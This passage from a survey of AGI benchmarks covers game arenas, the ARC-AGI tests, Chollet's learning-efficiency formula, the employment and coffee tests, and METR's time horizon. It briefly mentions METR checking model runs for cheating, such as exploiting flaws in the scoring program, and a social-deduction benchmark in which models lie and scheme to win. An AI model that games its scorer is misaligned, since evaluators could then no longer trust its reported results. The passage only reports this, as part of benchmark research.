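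He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, measured how much training on some language-based games improves play in others. They trained a small language model on three social games that require players to coordinate with teammates and infer hidden roles. Against a much stronger model, its win rate rose from 33% to 81% in those games and from 39% to 54% in three games it had not trained on. The gain in the new games was about a third as large, even though all six games were of the same general kind.

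### Language models in Game Arena

Language models changed the question because a single model can play both chess and poker using what it learned from text, without separate training for each game. In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, which runs data-science competitions, opened Game Arena, a public platform for testing models on games. It began with a knockout chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. Matches had up to four games, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. OpenAI's o3 won the tournament, Chessdom reported.

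Chess tests only part of what a general intelligence test should cover. Kelly (2026) pointed out in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that chess players can see all the relevant information, while people making real decisions rarely can. Game Arena therefore added poker and Werewolf, in which two hidden "werewolves" try to avoid exposure while the other players question one another.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models play chess, poker and Werewolf. In chess, the model reads the position and all previous moves as text and must reply with a legal move. It gets no list of legal moves, and it loses the game after four illegal attempts. In poker, every pair of models plays 20,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, each series of deals is played twice, with the models swapping cards. Werewolf has eight players, and the rating accounts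 for the roles each model happened to get.

The table shows five of the models. The weakest model has a chess rating of zero by definition. The poker column gives average winnings per 100 hands, in units of the larger compulsory bet.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings | Werewolf rank out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1,325 | −15 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1,297 | +5 | 2 |
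| o3 | 1,009 | +30 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +18 | 4 |

The system that played chess best lost money at poker, where it folded too many hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues concluded that strength is not consistent across games. Deep Blue had shown that success in one game does not imply ability in others, and these results show that the same is true of general-purpose systems.

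Models might do well at chess by memorising published games. To test this, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues started some games from 20 popular openings, because the models otherwise nearly always chose the same defence. The ranking barely changed. The weaker models also made most of their illegal moves later in the game, when positions are less likely to match anything in a book. This suggests that the stronger models can work out what to do in unfamiliar positions, but it does not show that they could learn an unfamiliar game, since all the models were trained on a great deal of text about chess.

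By November 2026, Game Arena had ten games and 39 models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combined the results into one Elo scale that weights every game equally. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 424 points, 63 more than the next model, which corresponds to an expected score of about 59% against that model. Yet it came last of 39 in one of the board games. That result may reflect a failure to return valid moves in time, but such a failure would still matter to anyone who wanted to rely on the model.

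Weighting the games equally is a choice, as is picking a reference machine. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the games and got similar rankings, with at least four of the top five models staying the same each time. This suggests that the rankings don't depend much on how these ten games are combined, but it doesn't show whether a different ten would produce similar rankings.

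Schaul and colleagues expected games to be fast and cheap, but these results seem to weaken both arguments for using them. Plomecka and colleagues' 147,015 matches cost $1.44 million, or about $10 each, because a model may write thousands of words of reasoning before a move. The matches would have cost about $3.8 million without a scheduling program that stopped pairing two models once it was clear which was better.

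Some games also limit how much players can improve. With perfect play, checkers ends in a draw, and the first player wins Four in a Row. Two perfect players would therefore get the same results in these games even if one were far more intelligent. An open-ended Elo scale helps only while the players still make mistakes.

Game Arena's scores are also relative to the other models. No people take part, so a rating of 424 does not show whether a model plays as well as an average person.

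### Long games and learning from practice

Long video games test whether a system can keep a plan going for days. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a role-playing game that takes most people a few dozen hours. The first complete run took about 813 hours, and a later one took 406. The model had trouble interpreting the screen, so an independent engineer built software that read the game's memory and gave the model facts about the map as text. The run is therefore better evidence that the model can persist at a long task than that it can interpret what is on the screen.

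Epoch AI tested whether models learn from repeated play, using the card game *Earthborne Rangers*. The models get the rulebook and a card database, play through part of the game 10 or 30 times, and can take notes. Only the last fifth of the attempts counts toward the score, so the models can use the earlier ones to learn, as Schaul and colleagues had proposed. According to Epoch AI, players can complete up to 21 objectives, and the best human completed all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed far below the expert human score of 20 and did not improve over 30 attempts. People can also need dozens of attempts to master the game, but they improve with practice.

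Models seem to benefit more from practice when they can write a program to play for them. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model an hour to write a bot for the strategy game *StarCraft* and test it in practice games, so the benchmark measures programming as much as play. The best predictor of a model's result was how often it had practised against strong opponents. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra, still won only 7% of its games against the three best bots written by people, who had much more time.

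Current models look more capable in social games. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) had models play many rounds of *Blood on the Clocktower*, a game like Werewolf but more elaborate. The models invented convincing lies, coordinated secret schemes and sometimes uncovered each other's schemes, though Patel also noticed limits in their long-term strategy.

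### A sample of the games people play

The results so far come from games that researchers picked. In *AI GameStore* (2026), Ying, Truong and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, tried to sample from all the games that people design for one another. Schaul and colleagues had wanted to draw games from a formal language, but Ying and colleagues rejected this approach because nobody would ever build or enjoy most of the resulting games. They argue that people make games as miniature versions of real activities, so a system that could learn any human game would have most of the abilities that people need.

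The benchmark uses simplified versions of 100 games, chosen from about 8,000 popular titles on the Apple App Store and Steam because a person could play them within a few minutes. A language model wrote each version, and a person played it and asked for corrections until it worked, which took about half an hour per game. Keeping 90% of the games private makes it harder for developers to train on them.

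Ying and colleagues gave 106 people ten games each, with two minutes per game. Seven models played all 100 games from screenshots. Because the models are slow, the game paused every second while they chose their next actions. The models could also keep notes. The researchers set the median human score in each game at 100 and combined the results with a geometric mean. The best model scored 8.5.

That figure is a geometric mean, which is very sensitive to failures. Ying and colleagues raised any score below 1 to 1 before averaging. If a model scored 1 in 35% of the games and 25 in the rest, its ordinary average would be about 17, but its geometric mean would be only about 8. The real results were roughly similar: models made almost no progress in 30–40% of the games and typically reached 10–30% of the human score in most of the others, although they beat the median person in a few easy ones.

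Models had the most trouble with memory, planning and working out how an unfamiliar game behaves, and they did worse in games that combined several abilities. Slow reactions were not the main reason for their poor results, because the models did about as badly in puzzles and turn-based games, which require little timing.

The comparison favours people because many of them have played similar games for years. That advantage is fair in a test of transfer, because using earlier experience is what Legg asked for. The sample of games is still narrow, since it leaves out those that take hours, need a mouse or depend on specialised knowledge. It therefore doesn't test the kind of study that chess requires, or most of the activities that games in general leave out.

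These results date from February 2026 and cover models of the GPT-5.2 generation, so they probably understate what current models can do. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra, using a specially adapted set-up, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that the benchmark compares a system's actions with those of the median human player.

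### Legg's conditions in December 2026

Machines have met the condition about perception, at least for simple screens. DQN did so in 2015, and Agent57 extended the result to all 57 standard Atari games. Language models can also accept screenshots of almost any game, but testers often give them text instead or pause the game while the model computes its next move.

AI systems partly meet the condition about range. Agent57 played games from only one console and needed a separate network for each. A single language model can now play chess, poker and Werewolf, which is a wider range in a more important sense. But no published result shows one system playing a large sample of popular games as well as ordinary people do.

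There is some evidence for transfer, but it is limited. SIMA transferred short skills to a new 3D game, and He and colleagues' model kept part of its improvement in new social games. Language models also bring general knowledge to every game they play, a form of transfer Legg did not mention. This kind of transfer is hard to measure in well-known games because the model may have read about them. New games avoid this problem, so ARC-AGI-3 and AI GameStore are better tests of Legg's milestone than chess or Atari.

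No system appears to have met all three conditions together on a very wide range of games. This is weaker evidence that AGI is far off than it would have seemed in 2011, when it was reasonable to expect machines to master games before harder intellectual work. Language models became good at mathematics and programming first, so a system might be able to do much of what people do at work before it reaches Legg's milestone.

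## Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Legg's milestone put no limit on practice, so a machine that needs decades of play to master a game could count the same as one that needs an afternoon. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that a measure of intelligence has to take practice into account. He considered a high score on a task that developers know in advance weak evidence of intelligence, because they can raise the score by adding training data or building in knowledge of the task.

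### How developers buy skill

Developers can make a system more skilled by building in knowledge, as Sanghi and Dowe did with their program for IQ tests. Chollet argued that such skill reflects only the engineer's intelligence.

They can also gain skill through practice. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations with good responses, and answers each new situation with the response to the most similar one. With unlimited examples, it could become superhuman at any video game and remain useless at everything else. A real example of heavy practice is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of *Dota 2* after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

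Adding more games to the test doesn't help if developers know which games to prepare for. Chollet therefore wanted tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system.

### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks:

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

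- $T$ is a task in the chosen scope. For human-like intelligence, the scope is the range of tasks people can learn.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value the tester puts on solving it.
- $C$ is one possible course of practice, and $p_C$ is its probability. The sum includes only the courses after which the system solves the task, so a system that often fails loses credit.
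- $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, which is how far the task goes beyond what the practice covered.
- $P$ stands for priors, the relevant knowledge the system starts with.
- $E$ stands for experience, the relevant new information it receives during practice.

Chollet measures the last three relative to $K(S)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of the shortest program $S$ that solves the task:

$$GD = \frac{K(S \mid S', A)}{K(S)} \qquad P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid A)}{K(S)}$$

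$$E = \frac{1}{K(S)}\sum_t \big[K(S \mid A_t) - K(S \mid A_t, d_t)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the system before practice, $A_t$ is the system at step $t$, and $d_t$ is the data it receives at that step. $S'$ is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly during practice. Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains, and experience is the sum of how much it could have learned at each step.

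Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. During practice, a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both points labels numbers above zero "true". This rule mislabels the test point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that copies the answer of the nearest stored point labels it correctly. If the shortest rule had also passed the test, the generalisation difficulty would have been zero, and the task would have added nothing to the system's score.

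In the C-test, the simplest rule behind each series gives the right continuation by design, so under Chollet's formula even the hardest series would have almost no generalisation difficulty. Finding the rule can still take a great deal of reasoning, but the formula measures information and not the computation needed to find the rule.

### Two systems with equal skill

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5, and the task's skill level and value both equal 1. Two systems each start with 200 bits of relevant information and always learn to solve the task. The quick learner absorbs everything the first time and needs 800 bits from practice. The slow learner absorbs only part of the information each time. Chollet counts information again if the system failed to absorb it earlier, so the slow learner's experience totals 3,800 bits.

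| System | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.125 |
| System with the solution built in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three systems are equally skilled, but the quick learner scores four times as high as the slow one. The third scores zero because nothing about the task is new to it.

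The quick learner could hardly have used less information. A system that ends up with the 1,000-bit solution has to get those bits from its priors or its experience, so the two terms can't add up to much less than 1.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system. Generalisation difficulty, priors and experience all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed, and a tester would also need to find the shortest solution and the probability of every course of practice. For a language model, even a rough estimate of the priors would mean working out how much of its enormous training text bears on one task. The tester can measure skill, though, and chooses the scope and the values.

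*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue partly about Chollet's proposal. One speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence is just efficiency in acquiring skill, but accepts that this efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Chollet claimed only that his definition was useful, and allowed that others may be valid.

### The break with Legg and Hutter

Legg and Hutter score an agent by the reward it earns, regardless of what it knew at the start. A giant lookup table of AIXI's choices could therefore score close to their maximum, but it would score almost zero under Chollet's formula.

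Chollet also rejected their attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale. He compared general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but could not survive on Venus or at the bottom of the ocean. Human thinking is specialised in a similar way. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but worse than a very simple algorithm at finding the longest. Chollet concluded that testers should use human tasks and compare only systems that can learn the same tasks and start with similar knowledge.

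This avoids having to weight every computable environment, but the tester still has to choose the values $\omega_T$ and a reference machine.

Learning efficiency is also different from superintelligence. A system could outperform the best surgeons, engineers and lawyers in the world even if it had needed a million times as much practice as they did. Chollet's measure is more useful for predicting how such a system would cope with work it had not been prepared for.

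### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet could not calculate the terms of the formula, so he designed a test to try to control them. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test taker then gets a new first grid and has up to three attempts to produce the second exactly.

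The puzzles give few examples, which limits the experience a solver can gain from them. To make the comparison between people and machines fairer, they rely only on ideas that some psychologists consider innate, such as objects, small numbers, simple geometry and goals. Chollet also kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private.

Developers could still prepare for the type of puzzle. The winning program in the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. By 2024, the best contest entry had reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a neural network to each puzzle during the test.

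Ordinary language models did much worse, with scores rising from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet said o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that GPT-family models had not shown before (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, which prepared it for the format but not for the specific rules in the test.

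### ARC-AGI-2

The second version, released in March 2025, kept the format but contained fewer puzzles that near-trivial methods could solve. Many new puzzles combine several rules, and people take about five minutes on each, up from 30 seconds. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), published that May, reports that o3 scored only 3%.

ARC Prize reported that by December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, while the year's contest winner scored 24% at $0.20. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. Small systems improved too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four contest teams passed 85% on the private puzzles with programs that run offline, and that the best reached 91.25%.

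ARC Prize believes that part of this progress came from a new way of preparing models for the test. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, few rules in the test would be new to the model. In support, ARC Prize cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids only as numbers but referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the standard ARC colours, but ARC Prize's instructions had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

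### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. Chollet had suggested in 2019 that an interactive test would measure intelligence more directly, because a tester could count how much feedback a system needed.

To make preparation harder, the designers kept 110 of the games secret and made them work differently from the 25 public ones. They also checked whether a single program no more than half as long as two separate solutions could solve two games. If so, the games were probably too similar.

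A system's score on each level it completes depends on how many actions it takes:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the system's number of actions, and $h$ is the median for people who completed the level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and scores are capped slightly above the human score so that one lucky shortcut doesn't distort the result. Only moves in the game count as actions, so longer reasoning before a move doesn't itself lower a model's score.

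ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and it could qualify if at least two of them finished every level, so a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

The table shows how scores changed on the second and third versions. The standard set-up runs every model with the same simple software, while the adapted one uses memory features provided by the model's developer. Most figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its other reports, and the standard scores for November come from Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models.

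| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
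| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The best score in March was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 97.7% presumably came from an adapted set-up, since the model scored 79% on the standard one.

Models that do well on the puzzles can still do badly in the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.4%. Differences in set-up may explain some of this gap, but a gap like this would also appear if some models had practised the puzzle format without becoming much better at learning in general.

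### How much the set-up matters

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves when the record became too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

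ARC Prize replied that a single set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since begun to report scores from both kinds of set-up. For GPT-6 Astra, the set-up mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7% on the adapted set-up with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points above its best score on the standard set-up. TNW also corrected a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different set-ups.

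Changing the set-up can even reverse a ranking. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard set-up but trailed it on the adapted one.

The adapted set-up seems fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were just thinking. It preserves a model's own work and doesn't supply strategies for the games. ARC Prize had better grounds for excluding software that people had designed for particular games. One such program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The standard set-up is still useful for testing how well models manage with the same limited memory.

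The low scores in March probably understated what models could learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games with nearly the same logic as public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, completed every level of all five, with a median of 24 steps to people's 23. The text versions could not reproduce all the spatial reasoning, and the public games are easier than the secret ones. Even so, the rise in scores from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months reflects changes in the test conditions as well as better learning.

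### What the scores say about efficiency

The best models now need less experience within a new game than people do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that, on the adapted set-up, the model took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, but concluded that the model had surpassed them.

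But counting actions in the game measures only the experience term in Chollet's formula. The models had also learned from vast amounts of text and other data before they started playing, and nobody has measured how much of it was relevant. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a test like ARC should not be used for systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. The comparison between language models and people is invalid under that rule.

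The rule seems too strict for ARC-AGI-3. The adults who took the test also had years of experience, including with games. And the formula counts only knowledge that helps with the task, so a model's familiarity with novels or tax law would hardly matter. Practice on thousands of similar games would matter a lot, but outsiders can't check whether a company's model has had it.

Systems that start with little knowledge still do much worse. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC, which learns from a single puzzle with no earlier training, solves 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network only on ARC puzzles, and argues that the benchmark is still unsaturated as a test of learning from little data. So even ARC-AGI-1 could still measure progress in learning efficiency if testers restricted prior training.

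Contest entries fall somewhere in between. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on an openly available language model that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours. While playing, the system tests guesses about the rules and writes down those it confirms, without training on the test games. It therefore learns during each game, but also depends on what the language model learned beforehand.

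People are still far cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, whose 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 secret games in that test. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. It also estimated that the brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy per game, but comparing that with a commercial price for computing exaggerates the difference. A much cheaper program, described by Case and Danger in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. It has no neural network and relies on built-in ideas about objects and patterns.

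When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet as saying that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize later called Astra's result meaningful progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh said that the benchmark measures only one specific part of AGI. ARC Prize similarly acknowledges that its games are less open-ended than the real world.

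## Practical milestones and tests of paid work

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are small, and their designers fixed the rules and the goal in advance. Some researchers wanted to test machines on ordinary activities instead, such as holding a job, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or earning a university degree. They proposed these tests without formally defining intelligence.

### The employment test

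In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Until programs can pass, the share of jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints Nilsson's sample of jobs, which includes receptionist, paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and replied that people do all of those things.

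The resulting percentage is easy to understand and doesn't depend on a reference machine. But the tester still has to decide how to weight the occupations. Suppose an economy has ten occupations, one of which employs half of all workers. A machine that can do only that job scores 10% if the tester counts occupations and 50% if the tester counts workers.

The test can also miss much of the progress machines make, because most jobs combine many tasks. A machine that could do nine-tenths of the tasks in every job, but no job completely, would score zero, while one that could do every task in a tenth of jobs, but nothing else, would score 10%. The list of jobs also has to stay fixed. Employers stop advertising jobs that machines have taken over, so a tester who used a new list every year would leave those jobs out of the score.

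*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes Nilsson's argument for general-purpose, "educable" systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs. He did not want developers to pass by building a separate machine for each job. A tester cannot tell from the percentage alone whether the jobs were done by one such system or a thousand specialised programs, but could find out by requiring a single system and recording how much training it needs for each new job.

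### Coffee and college

In July 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in *PC World* that no robot would ever be able to make coffee in a house it had never entered. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces the "coffee test" to this remark.

Adams and colleagues wrote rules for the coffee test. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home whose occupant has no connection with the researchers. It has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and equipment, make coffee to the occupant's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. They estimated that a ten-year-old could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice. They also thought cheating would be extremely difficult, because kitchens vary so much that the only economical approach would be to build a robot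 that could learn any similar chore.

Most of the difficulty comes from this variety, and a robot can make coffee without having to deal with it. In January 2024 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot that had learned to put a pod into a coffee machine and start it. The machine was on a table in front of the robot, so the demonstration was much easier than Wozniak's task.

Goertzel's "robot college student test" requires a robot to enrol in a human university, take classes as people do and get a degree. MIRI considered this probably harder than the coffee test, and the employment test harder still. For the academic part of a degree, this ordering turned out to be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4 did well on many university-level and professional exams in 2023, when finding the coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen was still too hard for robots. But to pass the test, a robot would also have to get to class,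 handle laboratory equipment and work with other students for several years.

### A landscape instead of a score

Adams and colleagues' roadmap grew out of a workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009. Its 12 authors, including Goertzel, chose seven scenarios as milestones.

| Scenario | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many unfamiliar games through a screen and a controller |
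| Preschool | Build with blocks, play with balls and talk to a teacher, as a robot or in a virtual world |
| Reading | Work through a school reading course and pass the children's tests |
| Stories and scenes | Describe a film in words, or turn a written story into a film sequence |
| School | Join a real high-school class as a character on a screen and learn from the textbook |
| Coffee | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home |
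| Employment | Learn any of the jobs people do, as Nilsson proposed |

They placed the scenarios on a map with two axes. One follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of child development, from an infant's movements to an adult's abstract reasoning. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised what children learn from other people and from their culture's tools, such as books. On this map, a research group can reach the milestones in any order.

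Adams and colleagues preferred this landscape to a single score partly because they thought human intelligence was too varied for anyone to build a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of it. In their view, Legg and Hutter's formula did not solve this problem, because human ability is biased towards the environments in which people develop, and nobody had described those environments mathematically.

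Researchers also disagreed about the order in which a machine should acquire abilities. Those who built robots that learn like infants expected perception and movement to come first, while those who worked with logic usually began with language and reasoning. A contest would have to rank or order the tasks, which would favour one of these approaches before anyone knew which worked.

The roadmap does contain something like a score. It lists 14 areas of ability, including memory, planning, social interaction and arithmetic, and proposes tasks for testing them. In one task, which checks whether a machine understands false beliefs, Ben moves a ball to another box while Sam is out of the room, and the machine has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. The roadmap suggests that doing well on diverse tasks covering a quarter of the areas would be interesting progress, half would be very substantial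 progress, and 90% would be almost enough. This rule gives attention the same weight as reasoning, which is as debatable as any other weighting. The roadmap describes the rule as a qualitative guide, not a rigorous measure.

They recognised that a developer might write a separate program for each task and join the programs with a simple switch. To prevent this, they proposed drawing the setting from a broad class, such as any preschool or any textbook, so developers could not prepare for a particular one. Many of the tasks also require learning, so even specialised programs would need some flexibility.

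### Why partial progress is hard to measure

Goertzel thought there might be a deeper reason why nobody had found a good test of partial progress. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) imagine that human-level AGI needs ten components, such as different kinds of memory that each have their own way of learning. A system with all ten works, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. They called the components' dependence on each other "cognitive synergy" and stressed that the number ten was only illustrative.

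A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows how large the effect could be. If a task succeeds only when ten components all work, and each works independently with probability $p$, the task succeeds with probability $p^{10}$.

| Reliability of each component | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If each component of a system were 80% reliable, the team building it would have done much of the work, but the system would still fail nearly nine times out of ten.

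Goertzel and Wigmore then added a stronger assumption. They supposed that, for any particular task, a developer can build something that is much simpler than six of the ten components and does the task better. Components that have to work together need extra flexibility, so they are harder to build than components for a single purpose. If this is right, a narrow program will beat a half-finished AGI on every intermediate test. A project's score, high or low, would then be poor evidence of whether it is making progress towards AGI.

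Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers should not worry much about producing impressive intermediate results. This is convenient for developers, because it means nobody could tell a project close to success from one that would never work. The pair said they were not trying to avoid tests of their own software and would celebrate if someone found a good measure, and they acknowledged that they had proved nothing.

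In the discussion that followed, Russell Wallace suggested using many tasks, since a single test measures little of a general ability. Goertzel replied that the ranking of systems would then depend on how the tasks were weighted. Richard Loosemore wanted to see how a system had learned each skill, so that a coffee-making robot would count only if it had a history of learning. Goertzel answered that a developer could program the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually.

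Evidence from some areas supports the claim about narrow programs. Sanghi and Dowe's short program had already passed IQ tests without any general ability, and specialised chess programs still easily beat general-purpose models. But the claim failed for understanding stories, one of the tests on Goertzel and Wigmore's list. General language models became better at answering questions about texts than earlier specialised programs.

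Language models are also strong evidence against the idea that an incomplete system can hardly do anything. They were useful for writing and programming while they still had poor memory and could not control a body. This is possibly because developers trained a single network on a huge range of text, which improved many abilities together, rather than building ten separate components and connecting them. Synergy may still matter for projects that try to assemble AGI from parts, as Goertzel's OpenCog did.

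In a later survey of the field, Goertzel still considered tests of final success relatively straightforward and measures of partial progress controversial. By 2026 the situation had almost reversed, and researchers tracked partial progress with dozens of benchmarks but disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived.

### Legg's forecast of a proto-AGI

On December 31, 2011, Legg predicted "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years". The system would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, and it would have learned essentially all of these abilities. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. The table compares these conditions with what AI systems could do at the end of 2019.

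| Condition | State of the art in 2019 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Neural networks labelled photographs about as accurately as people | Yes |
| Sound | Neural networks transcribed recorded phone calls about as accurately as professionals | Yes |
| Movement | OpenAI's robot hand learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, though an ordinary algorithm chose the turns | Yes, at a basic level |
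| Language | GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs but often lost the thread | Yes, at a basic level |
| Simple problems, including new ones | DQN and its successors learned many games, but each game required a new network | Weakly |
| All of these in one system | No such system | No |

Legg was therefore right about most of the separate abilities but wrong about the combined system. Gato came closer in 2022 but did not process sound. GPT-4o combined language, vision and sound in 2024 but did not control a robot. What counts as "impressive" is debatable, though not so much that the forecast could be judged correct by its deadline.

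The forecast shows a weakness of any list of milestones. Someone who counted abilities in 2019 would have said that Legg's proto-AGI was nearly complete, even though nobody had shown that one system could combine those abilities.

### METR's time horizon

METR rates each task by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon is not the length of time a model can work, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

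METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Pay skilled professionals to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, use an expert's estimate instead.
2. Run the model six times on every task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
3. Check the runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.
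4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and find where it crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, which means it falls smoothly from near 1 on short tasks to near 0 on long ones:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

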